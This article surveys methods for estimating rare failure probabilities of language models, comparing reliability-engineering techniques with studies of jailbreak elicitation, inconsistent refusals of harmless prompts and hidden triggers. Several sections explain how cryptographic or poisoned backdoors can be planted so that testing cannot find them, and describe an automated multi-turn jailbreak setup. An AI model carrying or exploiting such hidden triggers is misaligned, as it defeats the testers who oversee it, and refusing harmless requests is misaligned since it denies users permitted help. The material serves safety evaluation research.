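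The estimate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233, or about 1 in 4,300, from 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 runs. Crude Monte Carlo with the same number of runs would have found 0.9 failures on average. If successive samples are as strongly correlated as in the earlier example (γ = 3), the relative standard error is about 31%, and crude Monte Carlo would need some 46,000 runs, about twelve times as many, to reach the same precision.

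The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the original prompts, so this estimate describes Claude and the filter together. It also covers randomness in both the prompt and the response, because Eshra and colleagues sampled Claude's output as in ordinary use. For the open models, they always took the most likely token, so only the prompt was random.

At high reasoning effort, Claude reached the 20,000-token limit with an estimated probability of 0.0335%. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the probability was 1.3%. In nearly every GPT-5.4 response that reached the limit, hidden reasoning had used all the tokens, so the user would have received no text.

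### The reference model changes the answer

Eshra and colleagues also tested ten open models. For eight of them, they built the prompts once from the target's own embeddings and once from those of Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. The estimated probabilities of a response of at least 20,000 tokens were:

| Target model | Prompts from its own embeddings | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
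| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.39% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Many of these events are not rare. In 16 of the 40 estimates for open models, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts led to a failure, and the procedure stopped there without using subset simulation.

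Eshra and colleagues describe the effect of changing the reference model as up to two orders of magnitude. The largest gap in their results is a factor of 59, between two tests of Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 that differed only in the gibberish used.

They recommend using the same reference model for every target, so that all targets see the same prompts. This makes the comparison fair, but the measured difference between targets can still depend on the reference model. Two newer models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B, both received prompts from two shared reference models. On prompts from one reference model, their probabilities of a repetitive response were close, at 5.7% and 5.0%. On prompts from the other, they were 0.61% and 0.09%, a sevenfold difference.

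Other settings that have little to do with the target also affect the results. With Qwen3-0.6B as the reference, Qwen3-14B's probability of an overlong response fell from 1.0% for 20-token prompts to 0.39% for 40-token prompts and 0.09% for 80-token prompts. Eshra and colleagues also replaced the rule with a plain random projection that ignores how the embeddings vary. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 with its own embeddings, this cut the median response length from the 20,003-token cap to 592 tokens.

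### How accurate are the estimates for the prompts they use?

Given a fixed distribution, researchers can still check the estimates against crude Monte Carlo. Eshra and colleagues did this for four combinations of model and failure event, running RARETRAP five times on each. In all four, the average of the five runs fell inside the 95% interval from crude Monte Carlo. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks cover.

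An estimate from a single run is less certain. Raising the threshold for Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 from 20,000 tokens to 100,000 increased the estimate from 0.93% to 1.5%. The true probability can't rise this way under one fixed distribution, because every response that reaches 100,000 tokens also reaches 20,000, so the increase must come from sampling error or a new random draw of the mapping. Qwen3-14B's estimate also rose when its threshold was raised, from 0.39% to 0.76%. Errors of this size don't matter much for an order-of-magnitude estimate, but they are as large as some of the differences between models.

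Ties are another problem, which structural engineers with a continuous margin seldom have. Many values of z give the same prompt, and different prompts can give responses of exactly the same length. Suppose the threshold for the worst tenth is 275 tokens, and 300 of the 1,000 samples reach it because many have exactly 275. The true factor for this level is about 0.3, but the formula still multiplies by 0.1, so the estimate is three times too low. In one test on Qwen3-14B with 100 random numbers instead of 200, the first two thresholds were both 275. The second level had made no progress, but the formula would still have divided the probability by ten. Eshra and colleagues gave no estimate for that test, and the current version of RARETRAP doesn't correct for ties.

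## Do language models have a failure boundary that a method can follow?

By giving prompts numerical coordinates, Eshra and colleagues made it possible to run subset simulation on them. But the engineering methods need more than coordinates. They also rely on four conditions:

- Nearby inputs behave alike. A Gaussian process uses each run to predict the results of similar inputs.
- Severity rises on the way to failure. Subset simulation keeps the worst tenth of each sample because it expects those inputs to be closer to failure than the rest.
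- Failure regions are few and large enough to find. A method can't concentrate on a region until a run has landed in it or near it.
- Repeated runs agree. AK-MCS classifies every input as either failing or safe, and a noise-free Gaussian process treats a single run as exact.

Crude Monte Carlo needs none of these conditions. Language models meet each one only in part, and a hidden trigger can make the first three fail completely.

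### Small changes in wording

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave five models 370 harmful requests, each in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original form and a harmful one in at least one other form. The most dangerous form varied by model.

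These results also show that a request that fails in one wording is more likely to fail in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to 14.9% of requests in the wording that caused the most failures. If only those requests had failed in the other wordings, 14.9% would have failed in at least one wording. If failures in different wordings had been independent, the share would have been about 42%. The actual figure was 27.8%, roughly halfway between. For GPT-4o-mini, the corresponding figures were 13.5%, 37% and 16.8%, so its failures overlapped much more. Some of the overlap may arise because three of the rewordings used the same translation software.

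Models can be just as inconsistent about harmless prompts. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, collected about 10,000 harmless prompts that resemble risky ones, in groups of rewordings. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of them. The researchers compared each refused prompt with the most similar accepted ones and rated 41% of Mistral's refusals as seriously inconsistent, but only 0.4% of Qwen's. The rating doesn't just count contradictions, because it depends partly on how differently the model processes the two prompts. Still, the result suggests that two models with the same refusal rate can have very different boundaries.

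The number of words changed in a prompt is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour will change. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) reports that asking whether an action was acceptable, instead of asking the model to do it, raised the refusal rate from 52% to 88%. Adding the requester's motive raised it only from 55% to 63%. Other changes have a more gradual effect. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a model refused harmless phrases less often as rewording made them less similar to the harmful requests used in its safety training.

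A Gaussian process can handle input variables that matter to different degrees by giving each its own length-scale. But with raw text, the tester first has to work out which features matter, such as "asks for a judgement", and turn them into input variables.

### Flat steps

A grader may give every refusal the same score, however close the model came to complying, whereas a structure's safety margin usually changes a little whenever the load does. Eshra and colleagues used continuous coordinates, but different coordinates can still get the same score, so their method can run into ties.

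Engineers have the same difficulty with power grids, where a component either works or doesn't and the performance function jumps between values. Chan, Papaioannou and Straub (2022) studied this difficulty in *An adaptive subset simulation algorithm for system reliability analysis*, using a random variable with seven possible values. Only the lowest is a failure, with probability 1 in 100,000. For the other six values, from lowest to highest, the probability of being at or below the value is 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100, 1 in 10, 1 in 2 and 1.

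With 1,000 samples per level, subset simulation sets the threshold at the 100th-lowest value. In about half of all attempts, slightly fewer than 100 samples lie at or below the fifth value, so the threshold falls on the sixth. Half of all inputs lie at or below the sixth value, but the method still multiplies by 0.1, making the estimate five times too low. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average estimate was 97.8% too low.

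Chan and colleagues propose an adaptive version that multiplies by the share of samples that actually meet the threshold. If the threshold hasn't moved, this version requires a strictly better value and extends the Markov chains until at least 50 samples reach such a value. Its average estimate was only 3.5% too high, with a relative standard error of 38% from about 6,000 runs. Crude Monte Carlo with the same number of runs would have a relative standard error of 409%.

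Larger steps take more runs, and on a large enough step the method is no better than crude Monte Carlo. In a harder version of the example, the probability drops from 3 in 100 to 5 in 100,000 in one step, a factor of 600. Ordinary subset simulation got stuck in an endless loop. The adaptive version succeeded but needed about 45,000 runs, since getting 50 samples past a step that size takes about 30,000. If a grader gave the lowest score to all but 1 in 10,000 prompts, the first step alone would take about 500,000 runs.

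A finer score helps only if it rises toward the failure region, and Breitung's counterexamples show that it may not, even when it is a continuous function of two inputs.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts on four models, 20 times each, with five runs at each of four temperatures (the setting that controls how random the output is). A grader labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label.

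At the highest temperature, 13% to 24% of prompts changed label within the five runs. At temperature 0, where the model takes the most likely token, 5% to 12% still did. Small differences in the hardware's arithmetic or an inconsistent grader can cause such changes. Zhou and colleagues repeated the original requests five times at temperature 0 on two models and found no changes, but they only distinguished harmful answers from the rest, so a shift from refusal to partial compliance, which Larsen counted, might not have changed their label.

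With sampled output, a prompt's elicitation probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so there may be no sharp boundary between failing and safe prompts. If e(x) is the elicitation probability of prompt x and f(x) is the probability that the prompt arrives, then

p = Σ f(x) · e(x).

Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 90%, 1 in 10 has an elicitation probability of 1%, and the rest never fail. The overall failure probability is then p = 0.00009 + 0.001 = 0.00109. A method that counts only the prompts that fail more often than not would estimate p as 0.0001, about one eleventh of the true value. It would miss over 90% of the failures, which come from prompts that nearly always get a safe answer. A surrogate therefore has to predict the elicitation probability e(x) itself, including its small values.

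A gradual change can also be useful. If rewording a prompt raises its elicitation probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the tester is moving in the right direction, even though the model still refuses almost every time. But detecting the difference takes thousands of runs per prompt, unless the tester can calculate the elicitation probability from the model's token probabilities.

### Failures that share a number

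Failures can be easy to find even without a smooth boundary. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on nine school maths templates, each with about 100,000 equally likely versions that differ in names, objects and numbers. In one template, a juggler has a number of balls, a given fraction of them are golf balls, and a given fraction of those are blue. Each model answers each problem several times, and the problem counts as a failure if the majority vote is wrong or tied.

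On this template, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when the second fraction was 2/7. An even spread across the 31 possible fractions would give 2/7 only 3% of the failures. The model therefore failed about 140 times as often with 2/7 as with the other fractions, though still on only about 1 problem in 100. A tester who saw it succeed with 1/4 and 3/10 would have no reason to suspect 2/7, which lies between them.

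A Gaussian process that treated the fraction as a point on a line would smooth this spike away. Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method instead, as O'Kelly and colleagues did for simulated traffic. It makes no assumption that neighbouring values behave alike:

1. Start with a proposal distribution in which every value of each variable is equally likely.
2. Draw a batch of problems from the proposal and run the model on them.
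3. Keep the failures and give each its importance weight.
4. For each variable, work out what share of the weighted failures has each value. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards these shares.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.
6. Mix the result with some of the original distribution and use it for importance sampling.

If 2/7 accounts for 82% of the weighted failures in every round, its probability in the proposal rises from 3% to 11% after one round and to 55% after ten. The mixing in step 6 keeps the proposal from leaving out any problem that the original distribution can produce. If the original distribution makes up 10% of the final proposal, every problem keeps at least a tenth of its original probability, so no failure can have a weight above 10.

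The results covered 17 combinations of model and template, each at the highest number of votes tested (16 or 24). Sampling with a 10% share of the original distribution reduced the number of samples needed to match the precision of uniform sampling by a median factor of 4.6. The reduction ranged from none to a factor of 156, and the second largest was a factor of 17.

The factor of 156 came from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a problem about harvesting fruit. In one count, 81% of its failures had a field size of 35. When the final answer was a majority vote of 16 answers, the reported measure of concentration implies that about 99% of failures shared one field size and about 99% shared one number of fruit per unit of area. The model's outputs show that it kept getting 35 × 43 wrong, which explains the concentration. With four votes there was almost no saving, because random slips spread the failures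 over many other problems. The factor of 156 therefore applies only to the 16-vote system, while chatbot users normally see one answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may work less well without voting.

The maths problems are marked only right or wrong, so the method can't improve its proposal until a batch contains a wrong answer. Nine of the 27 combinations of model and template had no failures in 100,000 problems, so the study could give only upper bounds for them. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000, but the smallest failure probability the study estimated was 1.7 in 10,000. The savings are also for the best settings, which the researchers identified by comparing each setting's estimate with a nearly exact answer that a tester wouldn't normally have.

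Power-grid researchers Chan, Papaioannou and Straub (2022) address two other weaknesses of this approach in *Bayesian improved cross entropy method for network reliability assessment*. If a value is missing from the sampled failures, the proposal can give it zero probability, which makes the estimate far too low. They therefore reserve some probability for unseen values, much as the mixing in step 6 does. They also warn against converting discrete inputs into continuous ones, because the cross-entropy method then often fails to converge.

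The other weakness is that the proposal treats the variables as independent. Suppose a model fails only on 2/7 with 84 balls and on 3/8 with 40 balls. An independent proposal also draws 2/7 with 40 balls and 3/8 with 84, which wastes half of its samples. *Bayesian improved cross entropy method with categorical mixture models* (Chan, Papaioannou and Straub, 2023) uses a mixture of proposals, which can cover each combination separately, and reports much better estimates than with an independent proposal.

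For harmful outputs, testers would have to choose variables that failures are likely to share. Phrasing alone doesn't look promising, since Zhou and colleagues found no form of request that was consistently the worst in their tests. Topic may work better. Larsen sorted the prompts into 12 categories and found the highest compliance rate, 46%, among the 112 requests related to copyright.

### A trigger that leaves no trail

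Suppose that every prompt consists of three tokens, drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, and that the model fails on exactly one prompt. The grader scores that failure as 1 and everything else as 0. There are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible prompts, so the failure probability is 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Crude Monte Carlo would need 125 trillion runs on average to find one failure.

Safe runs give a surrogate nothing to learn from, because they all return the same value. Let g = 0.5 − score, so that every safe run, which scores 0, returns 0.5. A Gaussian process fitted to these results predicts 0.5 everywhere, with a standard deviation of zero. AK-MCS then classifies every candidate as safe, stops and reports a failure probability of zero. The tester could force it to continue by fixing the standard deviation at a larger value, but each run would still rule out only one prompt.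 After a million different prompts, the chance of having found the trigger would be 8 in a billion.

Finding the trigger would not solve the problem either. A surrogate built on the assumption that similar prompts behave alike would then predict failures for prompts close to the trigger. But 149,997 prompts share exactly two of the trigger's three tokens in the same positions, and all of them are safe. If the surrogate classified them as failures, the estimate would be about 150,000 times too high.

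Subset simulation fails because all 1,000 samples in the first level have the same score, so the choice of the worst tenth is arbitrary and the next level starts no closer to the trigger. Each level still multiplies the estimate by 0.1. After 14 levels the estimate would be 10⁻¹⁴, which is close to the true value, but it would be the same for a model without any trigger. The adaptive version would detect the lack of progress and try to collect 50 samples beyond the step, which would take about 6 × 10¹⁵ runs. The cross-entropy method would keep its original proposal distribution because it would have no failures to fit a new one to.

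These methods fail to find the trigger because a partly correct trigger doesn't raise the score, not because the trigger is rare. Suppose the score instead rose by a third for each correct token in the right position. A tester could then try all 50,000 tokens in one position at a time and find the three-token trigger in at most 150,000 runs, even though the failure probability would still be 8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

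A realistic trigger could be much broader. Hilton's imagined model, which misbehaves when given enough evidence that the year is 2032, would react to many different documents. Its failure probability might be far higher, but its output could remain just as harmless until the evidence was strong enough. A tester with access to the model's internal activations might see them change before the output does.

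### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Access to the inside of a model doesn't always help. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can give a classifier a backdoor, a hidden way to change its output, that no efficient tester can find by running the model. The proof covers classifiers from any training procedure. Like much of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.

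The backdoor uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The trainer adds a circuit that treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the circuit changes the output; otherwise the output is the same as the original classifier's. If a signature has 256 bits and only one value is valid for each message, a random input passes the check with a probability of about 1 in 10⁷⁷. A nearly correct signature fails in the same way as any other invalid one, so a search method can't tell whether it is getting closer. Even a tester who can read the whole network can't efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor, although the circuit may be visible.

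Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a backdoor's existence can stay hidden from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The result applies to a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. The malicious trainer follows the prescribed procedure but replaces the random numbers with others that only look random. Telling the two apart would require solving certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard.

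The signature theorem applies to more than the methods described so far. Any efficient procedure that only runs the model on chosen inputs will give practically the same estimate for the clean classifier and the backdoored one. That estimate can still be correct under the ordinary input distribution, because backdoored inputs must be extremely rare there or random testing would expose them. It doesn't apply to inputs chosen by someone who holds the key, who can produce a failure at will.

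Neither theorem shows that ordinary training creates such backdoors. In both, someone plants the backdoor deliberately, by adding a circuit or tampering with the random numbers. The proof for a tester with full access covers simple networks, not large language models trained by adjusting all their weights. Goldwasser and colleagues call that construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a similar backdoor could survive further training.

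Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a reason to doubt that a model could learn a cryptographic trigger from examples alone. Suppose an attacker can influence training only through the labels that mark which examples contain the trigger. If training succeeds, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure to learn it. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples therefore can't be installed this way.

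Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

This argument assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't supply them. The three-token trigger is hard to find even without cryptography. Anyone who sees one example knows the whole rule, but a tester who sees only scores must search 125 trillion prompts to find one.

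## Can a surrogate predict which prompts will fail?

A surrogate has nothing to learn from when a hidden trigger causes the failure. Ordinary mistakes are more regular, and different language models often make the same ones. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses this overlap to test a new model with fewer runs. Of the methods for language models, it is the closest to the engineers' approach. A Gaussian process predicts the new model's score on each prompt, and the tester uses the uncertainty in these predictions to choose the next prompt to run.

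### Borrowing other models' results

Prompts have no natural distance between them, but Huang and colleagues don't need one for prompts that other models have already answered. Suppose N source models have answered M prompts, and let yᵢⱼ be 1 if model i failed prompt j and 0 if it passed. The prior for the new model then has the mean and covariance

mⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢⱼ

k(j, j′) = (1/(N − 1)) Σᵢ (yᵢⱼ − mⱼ)(yᵢⱼ′ − mⱼ′).

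The covariance replaces the kernel. Two prompts count as similar if the same models tend to fail both, even if the prompts have no words in common. Each run on the target model then updates the predictions as in structural reliability, with an allowance for noise. The estimated failure rate S over all the prompts is the average prediction, and the surrogate also gives its variance:

E[S] = (1/M) Σⱼ μ(j)

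Var[S] = (1/M²) Σⱼ Σⱼ′ kₜ(j, j′),

where kₜ is the covariance that remains after t runs. Estimating an average this way is called Bayesian quadrature. The next prompt is the one whose result would reduce Var[S] the most. The reduction doesn't depend on what the result turns out to be, so the tester can choose a whole batch in advance. AK-MCS can't do this, because it needs each result to find the next doubtful input.

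For example, suppose four source models have answered questions A, B and C. Two failed both A and B, two passed both, and all four passed C. The prior mean is 0.5 for both A and B, and 0 for C, so the first estimate of the new model's failure rate is 1/3. If the new model then fails A, the prediction for B also rises to 1 (ignoring noise), and the estimate becomes 2/3 after a single run.

The prediction for C can't change because no source model failed C, so its variance and its covariance with the other questions are zero. The method's selection rule therefore gives no reason to test C, and if the tester ran it and the new model failed, the prediction would still be 0. This hardly affects the average on a benchmark, but a new model's most dangerous failure may well be one that no earlier model had.

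The same Gaussian process can also be used to search for failures. Among the prompts whose predicted score, plus a margin for uncertainty, reaches a failure threshold, the method runs the most uncertain ones. On a fixed set of school maths problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 28% to 30% of the problems selected this way, compared with 7% of random ones. When another model wrote new problems based on the predicted failures, Gemini failed 21% to 31% of them, compared with 7% of problems written without guidance. The benefit was less clear on yes-or-no reasoning questions, where Gemini failed 26% to 40% with guidance and 30% without. The rates with guidance don't estimate Gemini's overall failure probability, because the method chooses hard prompts on purpose.

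### An error of one percentage point

Huang and colleagues tested the method with 16 models and nine benchmarks covering maths, reasoning, law and safety ratings. Each benchmark had 700 to 2,000 prompts. When they tested 1% of the prompts, or 7 to 20 runs, the method's estimates for Gemini 2.5 Flash were off by 0.2 to 6.7 percentage points. Random testing with the same budget was off by 4.0 to 10.8 points on average.

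In the main result, other methods needed 8 to 65 times as many runs to get within one percentage point of the true average on four of the benchmarks. The comparison counts runs only until an estimate first gets that close, and later runs can move it further away again. After 1% of the prompts, the error was 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points on three of these four benchmarks.

The saving is useful for developers who repeatedly measure an average, but it doesn't show that the method can estimate a failure probability of 1 in 100,000. One percentage point is 1,000 times that probability, so an estimate of zero would pass the accuracy test without a single run. The benchmarks are also far too small, since a set of 1,500 prompts would contain an average of 0.015 failures at that rate.

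A variant of the method shows how easily a surrogate can miss even fairly common failures. It rounds each prediction to a pass or a fail before counting, much as AK-MCS classifies every candidate. On two maths benchmarks, several versions of this variant had identical errors, 4.2 percentage points on one benchmark and 4.1 on the other. The most likely explanation is that they classified every problem as a pass, which would make the error equal to Gemini's entire failure rate.

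Huang and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased and that its error has an upper limit, provided the new model's scores come from the same distribution as the source models' scores. The limit is informative only if there are more source models than prompts. A developer with thousands of saved versions of a model might meet this condition, but the experiments had at most 15 source models. On one benchmark, the error was up to 100 times larger with a badly matched pair of source models than with a good pair. The method therefore groups models that make similar mistakes and gives no estimate if the new model's group has fewer than three models.

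### Predicting failures from the text of a prompt

Rare-failure testing requires predictions for prompts that no model has answered. For these, Huang and colleagues replace the earlier results with text embeddings, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar predictions. The embeddings worked less well than the earlier results. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the version based on earlier results beat random testing on all nine benchmarks, while a version with specially tuned embeddings beat it on only four.

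Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested more directly whether a prompt's text reveals that it can fail. They gave 5,694 prompts from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, to two small models and sampled five answers per prompt. They then trained a classifier on the text and embeddings of the prompts and used it to rank those with no harmful answers so far. A further 150 answers per prompt showed which of these could fail after all:

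| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no failure in five answers | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in 150 answers | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Failure share among the top-ranked 10% | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| Share of all hidden failures in the top-ranked 10% | 25.4% | 18.7% |

The classifier's ranking was clearly better than chance, but its top tenth still missed about three quarters of the hidden failures for Qwen and four fifths for Gemma. A random tenth would miss 90%. Ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures did almost as well for Qwen, finding 2.40 times as many failures as chance, compared with 2.54 times for the classifier. Much of what the classifier learned is probably that prompts similar to known failures also tend to fail, which doesn't help predict a new kind of failure.

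Some of the hidden failures may also be grading errors. One of the researchers checked 200 answers and found that about 19% of those the automatic grader had marked as failures were not actually failures. A single false alarm in 150 answers is enough to make a safe prompt count as a hidden failure.

These failures were not especially rare either. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 150 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 150 answers, but at 1 in a million the chance is 0.015%. The study therefore can't show whether a classifier could find prompts that fail as rarely as 1 in a million.

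### Choosing the tests but not the answer

An imperfect surrogate does less harm if it only chooses which inputs to run and the true results determine the estimate, as in the correction by Dubourg and colleagues. Machine-learning researchers call this approach active testing. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation enough to use it on large models. Their surrogate is a language model that is given up to 50 labelled examples in its prompt and is not trained further.

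The tasks were mostly simple classifications, such as whether a film review is positive or whether a sentence is hate speech. For each input, the surrogate gives a probability for every possible label. Combining these with the target model's own probabilities gives an expected loss, which is high where the two models disagree. Inputs with a high expected loss are more likely to be selected, and weights correct for this. If the tester selects T of M inputs, and qₜ is the probability of the input selected at step t, its weight is

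vₜ = 1 + ((M − T)/(M − t)) · (1/((M − t + 1)qₜ) − 1).

When M is much larger than T, this is close to the ordinary importance weight 1/(Mqₜ). The other terms account for the fact that the tester never selects the same input twice. The weighted average of the losses is unbiased even if the surrogate is poor.

Across four tasks and four versions of the target model, the median reduction in squared error was 32%, about the same as from labelling 1.5 times as many randomly chosen prompts. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked for a target with 70 billion. Berrada and colleagues also tried taking the estimate directly from the surrogate's predictions, but with surrogates that take so little compute, the results were usually worse.

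When the surrogate is merely uninformative, the method is still about as accurate as random testing. This held when the surrogate was a model with one billion parameters that did no better than guessing on a multiple-choice exam. One reason is that every input keeps at least a tenth of the probability it would have under random testing, a safeguard like the one in Kim and colleagues' maths tests. The tester can therefore still find a rare failure that the surrogate rates as safe, but only about a tenth as often as with random testing.

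Wrong labels did more damage. In one test on film reviews, active testing's squared error after 400 labels was 3.4 times that of random testing. Berrada and colleagues traced this to mislabelled reviews, which made up 75% of the 45 reviews with the highest loss. Both models probably agreed on these reviews, so active testing rarely selected them and gave them a large weight when it did. When real failures are rarer than labelling errors, those errors could easily dominate the estimate.

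Berrada and colleagues also estimate the error of a single run by repeatedly resampling its weighted losses. This worked well for the average losses in their experiments. But if each result is only a pass or a failure, a sample with no failures is all zeros, and so is every resample. The estimated error would then be zero, no matter how many failures the sample had missed.

### False alarms can be checked, but misses stay hidden

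The surrogates used by engineers are accurate enough to count predicted failures directly. For very rare failures this requires an extremely low false-alarm rate. Let r be the share of failing prompts that the surrogate flags, and f the share of safe prompts that it flags by mistake. The share of all prompts that it flags is then

r · p + f · (1 − p).

Suppose p is one in a million, and the surrogate flags every failing prompt but also one safe prompt in 10,000. Out of 100 million prompts, it flags 100 that fail and 10,000 that are safe. The raw estimate of p is then 10,100 in 100 million, about 100 times too high, although the surrogate classifies 99.99% of prompts correctly. Using more prompts doesn't correct this, because the number of false alarms grows in proportion.

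Running the target model on the 10,100 flagged prompts solves this problem. The tester finds the 100 real failures and estimates the failure probability at one in a million, with a relative standard error of 10%. Crude Monte Carlo would need 100 million runs for the same accuracy. A surrogate can therefore reduce the number of target model runs by a factor of about 10,000 even when 99% of its warnings are wrong, as long as the tester checks every flagged prompt on the target model.

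A tester could instead subtract the expected false alarms, using the standard formula for correcting an imperfect test:

p = (share flagged − f)/(r − f).

This requires knowing f almost exactly. In the example, a 1% error in f changes the estimate by one in a million, which is as large as p. To reduce that change to a tenth of p, the tester would have to measure f to within 0.1%, which takes about ten billion safe prompts.

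Misses are harder to deal with. If the surrogate flags only half of the failing prompts, the tester finds 50 failures among the flagged prompts and estimates p at one in two million. Nothing in these runs reveals the other 50, which are among the nearly 100 million unflagged prompts. Testing 10,000 of those at random would have only a 0.5% chance of finding one. If none of the 10,000 fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate among unflagged prompts is 3 in 10,000, or 300 times the true p.

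Online platforms face the same problem when they measure how often users see prohibited content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Pinterest runs every day. The system samples posts with higher risk scores more often, corrects for this with weights, and uses a small constant to keep low-scoring posts eligible. A language model then labels the sample. If one view in 1,000 is of prohibited content and the model wrongly flags one harmless view in 1,000, about half of the views it flags are harmless.

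Dobi and colleagues pay more attention to false alarms than to misses, because false alarms can inflate the measured rate many times over, while misses can lower it by at most 100%. That makes sense for tracking a trend. In a safety estimate, though, misses that lower the rate by 99% are far worse than a false alarm, because the true probability is then 100 times the reported one.

Correction is impossible if the classifier flags nothing, because the correction formula then has no flags to scale up, whatever the true defect rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case for a language model that checked the work of AI agents handling transactions. The checker recognised only about a fifth of the defect patterns, and in one batch it raised no flags.

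### A score from the grader's hidden states

The researchers behind *SCARCE*, which runs subset simulation with a learned performance function, accept that this function will be imperfect and try to measure both kinds of error. They start with labelled examples of failures and normal behaviour and convert each one into a list of numbers z, using a neural network. They then calculate a score, which they call a ruler, that shows how close z is to the known failures. One of the simplest measures how far z lies along the line from the average normal example to the average failure:

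G(z) = (z − o) · (b − a)/|b − a|,

where a and b are the two averages and o is a fixed starting point. Subset simulation then uses G to set its levels.

The first test used handwritten digits. Random noise changed each image, and a failure was a change in the classifier's prediction. Over 100 images, the average failure probability was 4.03 in 1,000, estimated from a million random samples per image. The five best rulers gave averages between 4.02 and 4.03 in 1,000, while ordinary subset simulation gave 9.6. Their average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of ordinary subset simulation, but this was due more to poor settings for ordinary subset simulation than to the quality of the rulers. The researchers took those settings from an earlier study, and the failure threshold turned out to be much too loose.

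The digit test also didn't test rare events. Crude Monte Carlo needs about 25,000 runs to estimate a probability of 4 in 1,000 with a relative error of 10%. The rulers used 660,000 to 715,000 queries per image, not much below the million samples used to compute the reference value.

For jailbreaks, the target was Llama-3.1-8B, which a second model attacked over conversations of up to 20 turns. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, graded the answers. An answer counted as a failure if the grader put the probability that it was unsafe above 80%. The numbers in z came from the grader's hidden states, the values it computes internally while reading the answer. The best ruler was the position of z along the direction in which the examples varied most.

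This ruler can't predict which prompts will fail before the target model has run on them, because it needs the model's answer to each one. Engineers would therefore call it a performance function rather than a surrogate, although it does give subset simulation a gradual score.

The ruler doesn't separate jailbreaks from other answers perfectly, so the method estimates the probability of a proxy event A, that the score exceeds a threshold. Let T be a real jailbreak according to the grader. Precision is the share of proxy events that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that are proxy events. The probability that both A and T occur can be written in two ways:

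P(A) · precision = P(T) · recall,

so P(T) = P(A) · precision/recall.

Suppose the proxy event has a probability of 2 in 100,000, 80% of proxy events are jailbreaks, and the proxy event covers 25% of all jailbreaks (its recall). The corrected estimate is 2 × 0.8/0.25 = 6.4 in 100,000. This accounts for the jailbreaks that the proxy misses, which checking only the flagged prompts would not. But measuring recall requires a representative set of labelled failures, which doesn't exist for a failure that nobody has seen yet.

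### Where the rarity comes from

Jailbreaks were common in this experiment, with attacks succeeding 5% to 25% of the time. The researchers multiplied this rate by an assumed share of hostile users. With one hostile user in 1,000, the result is between 5 and 25 in 100,000. Crude Monte Carlo could have measured the attack success rate to within 10% using 300 to 1,900 attacks, and the researchers could then have multiplied it by the same assumed share.

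For hostile shares from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the best ruler differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so this small difference doesn't establish how accurate the ruler was. The result also doesn't show that the method could find a failure that occurs in one attack in a million.

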